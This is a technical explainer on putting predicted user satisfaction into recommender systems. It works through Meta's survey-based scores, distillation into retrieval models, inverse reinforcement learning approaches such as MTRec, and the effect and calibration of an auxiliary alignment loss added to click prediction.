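These figures imply that users called about 39% of the videos a match. Labelling every video "not a match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly better than the old rules. Out of 1,000 answers, UTIS would find about 260 of the 393 true matches and wrongly label another 151 videos as matches. UTIS improves on the old rules, but users say that more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are not.

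Meta uses the score as one more input to the final ranking formula. Videos with high predicted interest get what it calls a modest boost, and those with low predicted interest move down. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports that people saw more niche videos and fewer that were merely popular.

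The change in high ratings in Meta's test is about eleven times the increase in five-star answers in Google's. The two aren't directly comparable, because Meta changed the final ranking, asked a different question and counted ratings differently. Meta's blog post doesn't give the test length or confidence intervals, or state whether the researchers corrected the survey results for nonresponse. The survey improvement is still more direct evidence than a learned metric because it comes from users' answers, but it measures interest match, which isn't the same as satisfaction.

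### Meta's likelihood-to-return score

Meta's second system predicts users' answers to the survey question about how likely they are to return for more posts like the one they have just seen. Bakhshi and colleagues call this measure Retentive Relevance. They predict it with logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The inputs include the ranker's engagement predictions, the user's recent activity, details of the video, the user's past interactions with similar content, and signs of negative feedback.

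The model treats "likely" and "very likely" as positive, and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as negative. The researchers left neutral answers out of the training data because including them reduced AUC by 2.3%. The output is therefore the chance of a positive answer among people with a clear opinion. Suppose one video would draw 40 positive, 10 negative and 50 neutral answers, and another would draw 70 positive and 30 negative. The model would learn to predict 0.80 for the first and 0.70 for the second, even though more people want more videos like the second. Google's approach of counting a middle answer as dissatisfied would give 0.40 and 0.70, ranking the second video higher.

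The ranking score then becomes

final score = base score + boost − demotion

where p is the predicted probability and

- boost = α if p > 0.76, and 0 otherwise
- demotion = β · (0.38 − p) if p < 0.38, and 0 otherwise

The constants α and β set the size of the adjustments. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.5, videos at 0.77 and 0.98 both gain 0.05, while a video at 0.37 loses 0.005 and one at 0.10 loses 0.14. Videos between 0.38 and 0.76 keep their base scores, so the model has no effect where its predictions are least certain.

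Bakhshi and colleagues set the upper threshold so that 80% of the videos above it would get a positive answer, and the lower one so that 60% of the videos below it would get a negative answer. Up to four in ten demotions are therefore mistakes. The demotion increases gradually, which limits the harm, because a video just below 0.38 loses very little. The boost starts abruptly, but it is the same size for every video that qualifies, so a video whose prediction is much too high gains no more than one that barely passes.

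The researchers ran a 14-day A/B test and reported the statistically significant changes. Their paper describes the figures both as percentage changes and as percentage points. Percentage changes are more plausible, since users report only a small share of content.

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | 0.004% to 0.056% |
| "Not interested" responses | −2.6% | −3.9% to −1.3% |
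| All negative feedback | −1.53% | −1.62% to −1.43% |
| Content that users reported | −1.36% | −1.47% to −1.25% |
| Reports relative to likes | −0.83% | −0.90% to −0.75% |
| Skips | −0.19% | −0.27% to −0.10% |
| Likes | +0.17% | 0.07% to 0.27% |
| Communication between users | +0.05% | 0.01% to 0.09% |

The score was mainly meant to bring people back, but it increased sessions by only 0.030%, or three in 10,000, and the confidence interval nearly reaches zero. Complaints fell much more. But the predictor uses signs of negative feedback as inputs, so a ranker that demotes low scores should reduce complaints whether or not the score measures an intention to return. Google's fall in dismissals is stronger evidence in this respect because its satisfaction head had no access to dismissals.

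The table also contains no survey results. The researchers trained a model on what people say about returning, but don't report whether people in the treatment group said they were more likely to return. A platform could find out by continuing to survey both groups and comparing the weighted answers.

The small effect on sessions may be due to the ranker using predicted survey answers. Knowing a user's real answer clearly improved predictions of next-day return, but for a video it is about to show, the ranker has only a prediction based largely on behaviour. Bakhshi and colleagues stress that answers have little in common with any single engagement signal, which is why the survey adds information. For the same reason, behaviour is a weak basis for predicting the answers, and much of the information may be lost in the prediction. The researchers could measure the loss by repeating the next-day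 test with predicted answers in place of real ones.

### Teaching other models to copy the score

Adjusting the final score can only reorder candidates that have passed the retrieval stage. If retrieval brings back fifty food scares and no explainer, no adjustment will put the explainer on top. To influence retrieval as well, a platform can use *distillation*, which here means training a model that needs less compute, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the satisfaction model, the teacher. *Gryphon-v2* (2026), a paper on a recommender that generates and ranks its own candidates, describes distillation as a standard way to align retrieval with goals that platforms set at later stages. It adds that continuous scores make better labels than yes-or-no ones because they preserve how strongly a user prefers one item to another.

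Meta does this with UTIS. The model scores videos during final ranking, and Meta uses those scores as labels to train the models that retrieve videos from a user's long history. Meta doesn't publish the loss it uses. *LazUnirec* (2026) gives a typical one, in which a retrieval model learns from a ranker's click scores, and the same loss works with satisfaction scores. For a list of one user's candidates, it turns the teacher's scores zᵢ and the student's scores rᵢ into proportions:

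tᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T₁) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T₁)

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ / T₂) / Σ exp(rⱼ / T₂)

and then penalises the difference between them:

L = Σ tᵢ · ln(tᵢ / pᵢ)

The temperatures T₁ and T₂ control how strongly the proportions favour the top items. Stopping the gradient keeps the student's errors from changing the teacher. Suppose the teacher predicts satisfaction of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50 for three videos. The corresponding log-odds are about 2, 1 and 0, and with T₁ = 1 the proportions are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the student's proportions are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, the loss is 0.52. Training moves the student towards the teacher's proportions, where the loss is zero.

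Comparing items within one user's list keeps the user's overall generosity from affecting what the student learns. If the user rates everything generously and the teacher's log-odds rise to 3, 2 and 1, the proportions don't change, so the student learns only how the teacher scores the videos relative to each other for that user. Generosity still affects Google's reward, which multiplies engagement by the whole prediction.

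Students also copy their teachers' mistakes, and can make them worse. *Unbiased Knowledge Distillation for Recommendation* (2022) finds that a teacher's bias towards popular items grows stronger in the student, because popular items contribute too much to its training. Its remedy is to sort items into groups of similar popularity and have the student learn the teacher's ordering only within each group. A satisfaction model could easily have this bias, because popular videos collect most of the survey answers.

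*Bridging the Gap* (2024), a study of distillation in video ranking at Google, also found that student models pick up the teacher's biases when they learn from its predictions and users' real behaviour together. The researchers use auxiliary distillation, which treats the teacher's predictions as a separate task so that they interfere less with what the student learns from behaviour. They report that the method has worked in several Google systems.

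UTIS produces labels only for videos that reach final ranking, so the student gets no direct correction on videos that retrieval usually misses. If the student starts to retrieve a new kind of video, its scores for those videos are guesses until the teacher has scored some of them. *Gryphon-v2* reduces this problem by having the teacher score candidates the current student generates, as well as items from past feeds.

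### Choosing how to use the prediction

None of these studies compares a reward, a score adjustment and distillation on the same platform. The results from Google and Meta can't show which is best, because the companies changed different stages and asked different questions. The methods clearly differ in cost, how easily a platform can undo them, and how strongly they optimise the satisfaction model's prediction.

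A score adjustment is the easiest to build. Meta's likelihood-to-return model is a logistic regression, and many of its inputs are predictions that the ranker has already made. The main upkeep is checking and refitting it whenever the ranker changes. Google's reward needs a recommender that already uses reinforcement learning, and each new threshold or formula needs its own long live test, but the platform doesn't have to run the satisfaction head when it serves recommendations. Distillation also moves computation from serving to training, but the training can be slow. According to *Bridging the Gap*, in each cycle Google trains the teacher continuously for months, then spends weeks training and live-testing the student. Google uses one teacher for several students, so it doesn't have to train a separate teacher for each.

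A score adjustment is also the easiest to undo. Setting α and β to zero restores the old formula at the next visit, although the ranker will have learned from some behaviour that the adjustment influenced. A reward is harder to undo because it changes the policy's parameters. If the satisfaction head favours the wrong videos, removing it from the reward stops further damage, but the policy keeps what it has learned until new training overwrites it. The platform can go back to a saved copy, but that copy won't have been trained on recent videos. With distillation, the platform has to find and retrain every student that learned from the faulty teacher.

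How strongly a system optimises a prediction depends partly on how many items it chooses from. Every satisfaction model overestimates some items, and selecting the highest scores tends to favour them. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest error among 100 candidates is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, and the largest among a million is about 4.9. Meta's adjustments apply to a limited set of candidates and have a maximum size, so they optimise the prediction least strongly. A distilled retrieval model is trained only to match the teacher's scores, but the platform then uses it to pick the best items from the whole collection.

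Google's reward has a stronger effect because repeated retraining on the policy's own results shifts it toward items that earn more reward. The hinge limits the gain from predictions far above 0.75, but it strongly rewards long videos that the head scores just above that point. The final ranker can still reject these videos, provided it doesn't depend on the same prediction.

Because of these differences, a first satisfaction model is better used as a small, capped score adjustment. The platform can test the adjustment against an unchanged control group until both groups have given enough survey answers to compare. If the adjusted group reports higher satisfaction than the control group, the team has reason to use the prediction in training as well, though its errors will be harder to remove there.

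## Inferring satisfaction from behaviour without surveys

The satisfaction models described so far all depend on survey answers, which are scarce and come disproportionately from satisfied users. Some researchers instead try to infer satisfaction from what people click and skip, using *inverse reinforcement learning*. This method starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it sensible, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that maximises it.

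### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning uses people's behaviour to estimate numerically what they value, but the same behaviour can reflect different motives. Suppose someone walks past the café next to their office every morning to reach another one ten minutes away. They may think the second café's coffee is worth the walk, or they may simply want the exercise.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the idea of inferring goals from behaviour to a 1964 question in control theory. Economists took it up in the 1970s to work out people's preferences from their choices.

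The method describes behaviour as a series of choices. At each step the person is in a *state*, which covers everything relevant to the choice, and takes an *action*. The action brings an immediate reward and leads to a new state. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps ahead counts for 0.9³, or about 73%, of the same reward now. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, counting both the immediate reward and discounted later rewards.

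If people always took the best action, their behaviour would reveal little about their rewards. As *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, a reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour optimal, so it can explain anything. Many methods therefore assume that people choose better actions more often, but not every time:

P(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

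The sum runs over all available actions. If someone clicks 30% of the items of a certain kind and skips the rest, the formula implies that skipping is worth ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, more than clicking. A constant reward no longer explains this behaviour, because it would predict clicks on half of the items.

### MTRec's mental reward

*MTRec*, published in 2025, applies this idea to recommendation. It models the user as the one making choices, whereas in most recommenders that use reinforcement learning, the recommender makes the choices and the user is part of its environment. In MTRec, the state is the user's history plus the item on the screen, and the two actions are a positive response, such as a click, and a negative one, such as a skip.

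The researchers call the user's private feeling about each action its *mental reward*. They assume that this feeling influences what the user does next, and that users try to maximise the total over time. MTRec then calculates the reward from Q:

V(s) = ln( exp Q(s, click) + exp Q(s, skip) )

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · V(s′)

Here s′ is the state that follows the action, and V is the value of being in a state. V is a little higher than the larger of the two Q values, because the user can still choose either action. Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of s′, so subtracting that discounted value leaves the immediate reward.

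The formulas come from *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), a method for imitating experts. Earlier methods often trained a reward and a policy against each other, which tended to be unstable. IQ-Learn trains a single network for Q and derives both from it. In MTRec's version, training maximises the average over past interactions of

ln P(a | s) − (1 / 4α) · ( Q(s, a) − V(s′) )²

The first term is the click loss with its sign reversed, so this part of the training is ordinary click prediction. The second term penalises large rewards, and MTRec sets α to 0.5. MTRec omits the γ by which IQ-Learn multiplies V(s′) in this term, but includes it when recovering the reward. The paper doesn't report the value of γ.

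### What the formula infers from a click

The calculations below apply MTRec's equations to simple cases, and the paper itself doesn't contain them. Subtracting the reward for a skip from the reward for a click gives

r(s, click) − r(s, skip) = ln( p / (1 − p) ) − γ · ( V(after click) − V(after skip) )

where p is the probability of a click. The first part is the click log-odds, which any click model supplies. Anything the method adds to click prediction must come from the second part, the difference in future value.

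Suppose 30% of people click the headline "Doctors beg people to stop eating this fruit", so the log-odds of a click are ln(0.3 / 0.7), or −0.85. Suppose also that a click prompts the recommender to show more headlines like it, so that the rest of the feed is worth 1.0 after a click and 1.5 after a skip. With γ = 0.9, the difference in inferred reward between clicking and skipping is −0.85 + 0.9 × (1.5 − 1.0) = −0.40. The click looks more rewarding than the log-odds alone would suggest, because people choose it even though it makes the rest of the feed worse.

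| Future value after a click | Future value after a skip | Inferred reward of a click minus that of a skip |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 | −1.30 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | −0.85 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.05 |

This follows from the assumption that users foresee the consequences of their clicks. If someone knows that one click on a celebrity story will fill their feed with celebrities for a week, and clicks anyway, they must really want to read it, so the correction is right for them. But most people who click the grapefruit headline expect an interesting article, and 24 of the 30 in the example are disappointed. If they also didn't foresee the effect on their feed, the formula wrongly treats their clicks as a willingness to accept a worse feed.

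The formula makes the reverse error with good discoveries. Someone may click idly on a video about astronomy and find a subject they enjoy for months. The formula counts those months as part of the reason for the click, so it estimates a lower immediate reward, as in the first row of the table.

Disappointed readers may click less on similar headlines afterwards, which lowers the log-odds of those later headlines and therefore their inferred reward. An ordinary click model given the same history can also learn this.

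### The action the user didn't take

Calculating the gap in MTRec requires the next state after both actions, but the user took only one. If the user clicked, the records contain the item that came next, but not what the recommender would have shown after a skip. The same problem arises in IQ-Learn, where Garg and colleagues note that recovering a reward requires a next state from the real environment or a model of how it behaves.

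MTRec's algorithm uses the logged next states and doesn't specify one for the other action. The method does need a reward for both actions, because its alignment loss pushes the recommender's click predictions up or down according to the gap between them. There are at least three ways to fill in the missing state:

- Reuse the logged next state for both actions. V(s′) is then the same in both rewards and cancels, so the gap is simply the Q-network's click log-odds.
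- Change the last action in the history from "click" to "skip" and keep the next item. The future values can then differ, but the calculation ignores that the recommender might have shown something else.
- Build a simulator of the recommender and use it to generate what would have followed. This is the most faithful to the theory, but errors in the simulator become errors in the reward.

With the first option, the alignment loss gets no information about satisfaction beyond what a click model could provide. With the other two, the future does affect the gap, but a click gets too much reward if the user didn't know it would spoil the feed. Anyone reproducing MTRec should first find out which option the original code uses.

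### Why MTRec predicts ten numbers

MTRec argues that one number can't represent a user's satisfaction, because satisfaction depends on shifts in taste and on circumstances the platform can't observe. The same video may please someone on a quiet evening and irritate them on a crowded train. The network therefore has ten outputs for each action, meant to be *quantiles* of Q. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value that 90% of outcomes fall below. MTRec averages the ten outputs to get Q and then recovers the reward as before.

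The usual way to learn quantiles is the *pinball loss*, which penalises overestimates and underestimates unequally. For the 0.9 quantile, it penalises guessing too low nine times as much as guessing too high by the same amount, so the best guess is too high nine times out of ten. This works because some errors are positive and others negative.

MTRec applies the pinball loss separately to the two terms of its training objective, and neither term ever changes sign. The logarithm of a probability between 0 and 1 is always negative, and a squared reward can't be. For the output at quantile level q, the total loss therefore reduces to

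(1 − q) · click loss + q · penalty on large rewards

The ten outputs are therefore ten click models, each with a different penalty. Suppose a user with a click probability of 0.3 has reached the last item, so there is no future term to subtract. If the levels are evenly spaced from 0.05 to 0.95, the first output converges to a click probability of 0.31 and a reward gap of −0.81, and the last converges to a click probability of 0.49 and a reward gap of −0.05. This spread comes from the penalty and would be just as wide for a user whose feelings never varied.

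In the paper's recommendation tests, the version with ten outputs usually did somewhat better than the version with one. Averaging several click models with different penalties may alone explain the improvement.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even with every next state known and a perfect estimate of every click probability, many different rewards would fit a user's behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for agents that always choose the best action. Give each state any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following to the reward for each step:

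γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. Over a long series of steps, these gains and losses cancel except for the first term, −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Since the agent's choices can't change the total bonus, the best behaviour stays the same. Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding this kind of bonus is the only change that preserves the best behaviour in every environment.

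But the bonus does change the reward for each action. In the grapefruit example, giving a potential of 1 to the state after a click and 0 to the state after a skip raises the gap between the click's reward and the skip's from −0.40 to +0.50. The user's click probabilities would be the same under both rewards, even though the click is worse than a skip under the original reward and better once the bonus is added.

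Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for people who choose better actions more often but not always, as MTRec assumes. Any set of future values is compatible with the observed behaviour, and each set implies a different reward. They also explain that when the actions are click and skip, every state has two unknown rewards but the platform observes only one independent number, the click probability, so one number per state remains undetermined.

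Click data can't determine the level of V, because adding the same amount to both Q values in a state leaves the click probability unchanged. MTRec still arrives at a single reward because its training objective includes a penalty that favours rewards close to zero, and this penalty sets the level of V. Favouring rewards close to zero is a reasonable mathematical convention, but there is no evidence that people's feelings follow it.

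*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows how little behaviour reveals about the reward behind it. Setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability, and all future values to zero, fits the data perfectly. The paper also shows that this ambiguity doesn't matter when comparing two complete ways of behaving in the same environment, because the differences between the possible rewards cancel out over time.

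A recommender trained on MTRec's rewards doesn't meet these conditions. The alignment loss uses the reward gap for one item at a time, so nothing cancels. A new recommender also shows different items after each click, which changes the user's environment. Garg and colleagues list this as a limitation of IQ-Learn, since the rewards it recovers depend on how the environment behaved when the data was collected.

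One of the two main ways to narrow down the reward is to observe the same person in different environments. Cao and colleagues prove that this determines the reward up to a constant if the environments differ sufficiently. A platform could approximate this with an experiment in which the feed reacts strongly to clicks for some users and hardly at all for others. If both groups still click the same items equally often after they have had time to notice, they probably aren't taking the feed's reaction into account, and the formula shouldn't include the future term.

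The other way is to fix part of the reward using outside information. Economists often set the reward for doing nothing to zero. Setting the reward for skips to zero would be simple, but skipping an upsetting video isn't the same as never seeing it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also allows for a second dataset that records average outcomes in each state. Survey answers could serve as this dataset for a recommender, but the platform would then need the surveys that the method was meant to replace.

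### When people don't choose as the model assumes

The calculations so far assume that MTRec correctly describes how people choose. If it doesn't, the inferred reward can be wrong even when its level is fixed correctly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. Most methods use a much simpler account. For example, they typically assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, while experiments suggest that people give extra weight to the immediate present.

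*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that very mild errors in the model of how people choose can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), finds that none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor, γ, or a wrong account of how actions lead to new states. Both problems apply to MTRec, because its paper does not report γ or specify the next states. In the grapefruit example, changing γ from 0.9 to 0.5 moves the gap from −0.40 to −0.60.

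Short-sightedness is the most relevant error for recommenders. If readers of the grapefruit headline think only about the article in front of them, their true gap is −0.85, and MTRec's formula overstates it by 0.45. *Human irrationality* (2021) studies such mistakes in simulations, including a grid where a simulated person heads for a small nearby reward because they can't see far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An observer who assumes the person can see everything concludes that they don't much want the larger reward. Across the simulations, using the wrong model of choice harmed the observer's inferences far more than the irrational behaviour itself did. When the observer knew how the person was irrational, the behaviour was sometimes more informative than rational behaviour would have been.

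This suggests modelling short-sightedness explicitly, but a platform would need to know how short-sighted its users are, which is difficult to learn from the same clicks. Skalse and Abate describe a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that there are always degenerate solutions when an algorithm favours simple explanations and uses one stream of behaviour to learn both a person's preferences and how they choose. For example, if a user clicks on a lot of scare stories, a platform can't tell from clicks alone whether they love the stories or dislike them and have poor self-control.

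### The evidence for MTRec's rewards

MTRec is practical because its reward model needs no human labels, trains on the same data as the recommender, and can reuse the recommender's network with a different output layer. Garg and colleagues tested the underlying algorithm, IQ-Learn, on a simulated one-legged robot and found a correlation of 0.99 between its rewards and the true ones. This suggests the algorithm can work, but the robot's demonstrations came from an expert at a task with a known reward, and people scrolling through a feed aren't experts at maximising their own satisfaction.

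The researchers say the mental reward is almost impossible to evaluate directly because nobody has the true values, so they offer two indirect checks. In the first, they average the predicted rewards at each of the first ten steps of users' histories in a dataset of Amazon book reviews. The averages fall from step to step, which they attribute to users getting tired as they interact with the recommender. But each step in this dataset is a review, and people can write reviews months apart, so fatigue within a session is an unlikely explanation.

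The second check compares the predicted rewards for the action each user took and the one they didn't. A noticeable share of the actions people took have low predicted rewards. The researchers interpret this as a sign that actions and preferences sometimes differ. However, any click model would produce the same pattern. If 100 people each have a 30% chance of clicking, about 30 of them will click, and the model will rate each of those clicks as less attractive than a skip, even if everyone who clicked was delighted.

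A live test on a short-video platform raised average viewing time, which measures engagement rather than satisfaction, by about 7%. The researchers acknowledge that they lack a systematic way to evaluate the reward model, and they plan a benchmark based on large studies with people.

A platform that already runs surveys could do a simpler test now. Among items with the same predicted click probability, it could check whether users give higher survey ratings to those with higher inferred rewards. If they don't, the inferred reward adds nothing to click prediction as a measure of satisfaction. Checking how well a reward predicts behaviour can't replace this test, because many rewards predict the same behaviour. *GraphRAG-IRL* (2026), for instance, also learns a reward from users' histories, and its task is to rank the next item that a user responds to positively. A reward can do well on this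 task and still be wrong about satisfaction.

### Using return visits instead of clicks

Another approach is to look at when people come back. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) starts from a model by Kleinberg and colleagues in which people use a platform partly on impulse and partly because it is useful. Both motives drive engagement within a session, so a platform can't tell how much of a long session the user would endorse. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, some content in this model is very useful even though people consume little of it.

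Agarwal and colleagues assume that both kinds of use bring people back, but that the effect of impulse fades faster. Each past session raises the rate of new visits by

a · β₁ · exp(−β₁t) + b · β₂ · exp(−β₂t), with β₁ > β₂

Here t is the time since the session, a is the expected number of extra visits due to impulse, and b is the number due to usefulness. If the impulsive effect lasts two hours on average and the useful one three days, almost none of the first remains after a day, compared with 72% of the second. The model can therefore separate the two from the timing of visits. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, enough data determines both parts uniquely, and then recommend items that increase the useful part.

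This method doesn't assume that every click is a considered choice, but it depends just as heavily on the assumption that lasting effects come from usefulness. The researchers say they don't model long-term addictive use. If someone watched prank videos every night for years and thought the time was wasted, the method would still infer that they found the videos very useful. The experiments also use only synthetic data, so they show that the method can recover the two parts when people behave as the model assumes, but not whether real users behave that way.

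## Adding a satisfaction term to the click-prediction loss

Google put predicted satisfaction into a reward, and Meta put it into a ranking formula. A ranker trained only on the click loss has no reward to change, but its developers can add a second term to the loss, called an auxiliary loss. MTRec's auxiliary loss, the alignment loss, raises the ranker's click predictions for items that the satisfaction model scores highly and lowers them for the rest. MTRec infers its satisfaction scores from clicks and skips, but any model that scores both clicking and skipping could supply them.

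### The alignment loss

The alignment loss is

L_align = −average of [ r(click) · F + r(skip) · (1 − F) ]

Here F is the ranker's predicted probability that the user clicks the item, and r(click) and r(skip) are the satisfaction model's rewards for the two actions. The expression in brackets is the average reward the user would get by clicking with probability F. The minus sign means that reducing the loss raises this reward. The ranker then trains on

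L = L_click + κ · L_align

where L_click is the click loss and κ is the alignment weight, which sets how strongly the alignment loss counts. With κ = 0, this is ordinary click training.

Only the gap between the two rewards, Δ = r(click) − r(skip), matters, because the expression in brackets equals r(skip) + Δ · F and the ranker can't change r(skip). However small the gap is, the alignment loss keeps falling until F reaches 1 if Δ is positive, or 0 if Δ is negative. Only the click loss keeps predictions between these extremes.

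### What the ranker learns to predict

The paper doesn't work out where the two losses balance, but the calculation is short. For an item that a share p of similar users click, the average loss is

L(F) = −p · ln F − (1 − p) · ln(1 − F) − κΔF + constant

and its slope is

dL/dF = (F − p) / ( F(1 − F) ) − κΔ

Setting the slope to zero gives

F − p = κΔ · F(1 − F)

This equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1. The left side is the distance between the prediction and the true click probability, so F equals p only if κΔ is zero.

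Suppose κ is 0.2 and the ranker has to order two items. One is a clickbait headline that 30% of people click, with a gap of −1. The other is a recipe that 25% of people click, with a gap of +1.

| Item | True click probability p | Gap Δ | Prediction F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait headline | 0.30 | −1 | 0.261 |
| Recipe | 0.25 | +1 | 0.291 |

The combined loss puts the recipe ahead of the headline, which would come first under the click loss alone. For small values of κΔ, the effect is close to adding κΔ to the log-odds of a click, so one item can overtake another if the difference in their log-odds is smaller than κ times the difference in their gaps. The two grapefruit headlines, with click rates of 30% and 12%, are too far apart to change order at κ = 0.2. With the same gaps of −1 and +1, their predictions would be 0.261 and 0.145, and κ would have to exceed about 0.54 to reverse them.

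The example also shows that F is no longer a click probability. The ranker outputs 0.261 for an item that 30% of people click, and more data wouldn't correct this because 0.261 minimises the loss.

The factor F(1 − F) makes the push weakest where the ranker is most confident. It is 0.25 when F is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when F is 0.01 or 0.99. A valued item with a click probability of 1% and a gap of +1 rises to 1.25%. This is a quarter higher, so the item can overtake others that people rarely click, but not popular ones. An item with a click probability of 2% would need a gap of more than 6 to overtake the clickbait headline in the table. The loss therefore does little for items that few people click, even when almost everyone who clicks is glad they did.

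### When the satisfaction term takes over

The click loss restrains the satisfaction term only while κΔ is small.

| κΔ | F when p = 0.01 | F when p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The change is sharpest around κΔ = 1. Above this value, even an item that nobody clicks gets a prediction of at least 1 − 1/κΔ, which is 50% when κΔ is 2. At κΔ = 10, items with click rates of 1% and 30% get almost the same prediction. If the satisfaction model greatly overestimates an item, a lack of clicks won't correct its ranking. Large negative values of κΔ can push even an item that everyone clicks far down the ranking.

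*HGenPush* (2026) describes a push-notification recommender that also relies on the prediction loss to limit how far the model changes. It tries to reduce clickbait with a reward based on what users do after they click. The researchers leave out the usual penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model because they expect the prediction loss to keep training stable. The formula above doesn't apply directly to their method, but any method that combines the two terms depends on their relative size.

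### Whether MTRec's gap can change the order

The worked example assumes that the satisfaction model gives clickbait a negative gap and the recipe a positive one. MTRec's gap may not have these signs. If a developer reuses the logged next state for both actions, the gap equals the log-odds of a click, which rise with the click probability p and are negative for every item with p below 50%.

F rises with both p and Δ, so the ranker would order items as before. With κ = 0.2, the grapefruit scare headline would fall from 0.30 to 0.27 and the plain one from 0.12 to 0.09. The alignment loss would only make the predictions more extreme.

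### Choosing the alignment weight

Because κ and Δ appear only as a product, the effect of κ depends on the scale of the rewards. If a retrained satisfaction model produces gaps twice as large, the same κ has twice the effect. A team should rescale the gaps to a fixed spread after each retraining and cap the largest, so that κΔ stays well below 1. MTRec gives a value of κ only for its simulator experiment, where κ multiplies a reward instead of a loss, so there is no published setting to copy.

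The usual way to choose a weight is a sweep, training the model with several values and comparing the results. In *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried relative weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 when they combined the click loss with losses that compare items in a list. Tenfold steps are a reasonable start because the right order of magnitude is rarely obvious.

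Choosing the best result is harder. In *Token-level Collaborative Alignment for LLM-based Generative Recommendation*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar sweep on a recommender built from a language model, varying a weight that set how much it learned from a conventional model's predictions instead of from users' actual choices. As the weight rose, the recommender's first choice matched the conventional model's more often. Accuracy rose quickly, peaked and then fell. The researchers attribute the fall to errors in the conventional model.

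Raising κ should increase the average reward that the satisfaction model predicts, so that average can't show when to stop. Click accuracy can't show this either, because it is highest when items are ordered by their true click probability, and so it favours κ = 0 for a well-trained ranker. To choose κ, a team needs a measure that the satisfaction model didn't learn from, such as new survey answers from a live test.

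### Comparing gradients

Gradients, the signals that tell each parameter how to change, show how much influence the alignment loss actually has during training. Most rankers calculate F from an unbounded score z. For one record, the gradients with respect to z are

- click loss: F − y, where y is 1 for a click and 0 for a skip
- alignment loss: −κΔ · F(1 − F)

It is better to compare the alignment and click gradients both on single records and averaged over many, because single records alone can understate the alignment loss's influence. With F = 0.3, κ = 0.2 and Δ = 1, the alignment gradient has a size of 0.042. That is a tenth of the click gradient's average size of 0.42 (0.3 after a skip and 0.7 after a click). But once F is close to p, the click gradients for an item's clicks and skips cancel out, while its alignment gradients all push in the same direction.

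The weight on a loss term is a poor guide to how much the term changes the network. *From Language to Behavior* (Chen, Yu et al., 2026) added an auxiliary loss with a weight of 0.1 to an advertising ranker at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The loss more than tripled the average size of the gradients in the part of the network that processes users' histories. This was intended, because that part had been learning too little from the main loss. An alignment loss with a similar weight could change a network as much without its developers expecting it.

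The balance can also change during training. *MetaBalance* (He, Ji and colleagues, 2022) examines a model that predicts purchases on Alibaba's shopping platform. One auxiliary task's gradient was much larger than the main task's in one part of the network, and a different auxiliary task's gradient was much smaller in another part. The researchers rescale each auxiliary gradient at every step to bring its size closer to the main task's, and they report ranking accuracy 8.34% higher than the best alternative method.

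Their method suits auxiliary tasks whose only purpose is to improve the main prediction, and they choose its settings by accuracy on the main task. A satisfaction term is meant to change the ranking, so settings chosen by click accuracy would tend to cancel its effect. Constant rescaling would also change the effective κ at every step, so the balance between the two losses would no longer follow the formula above. For an alignment loss, comparing gradients is more useful as a warning than as an automatic control.

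### Watching calibration

A click model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed click rates. For example, users should click about 30% of the items to which it gives a probability of 0.3. A common check is the calibration ratio, which *MARCO* (2026), a paper on predicting purchases after ad clicks, defines as the predicted rate divided by the observed rate. The overall ratio can hide miscalibration caused by an alignment loss. This would happen if the platform showed the two items from the earlier example equally often.

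| | Predicted | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait headline | 0.261 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Recipe | 0.291 | 0.25 | 1.17 |
| Both together | 0.276 | 0.275 | 1.00 |

Another common measure is expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins and averages the absolute difference between predicted and observed rates:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | observed rate in bin b − average prediction in bin b |

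Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total. With ten bins of equal width, the predictions for the headline and the recipe both fall in the bin from 0.2 to 0.3, so their errors cancel again. A better check is to group items by satisfaction gap and calculate the ratio in each group. If the alignment loss is distorting the predictions, the ratio will rise steadily from the lowest gaps to the highest.

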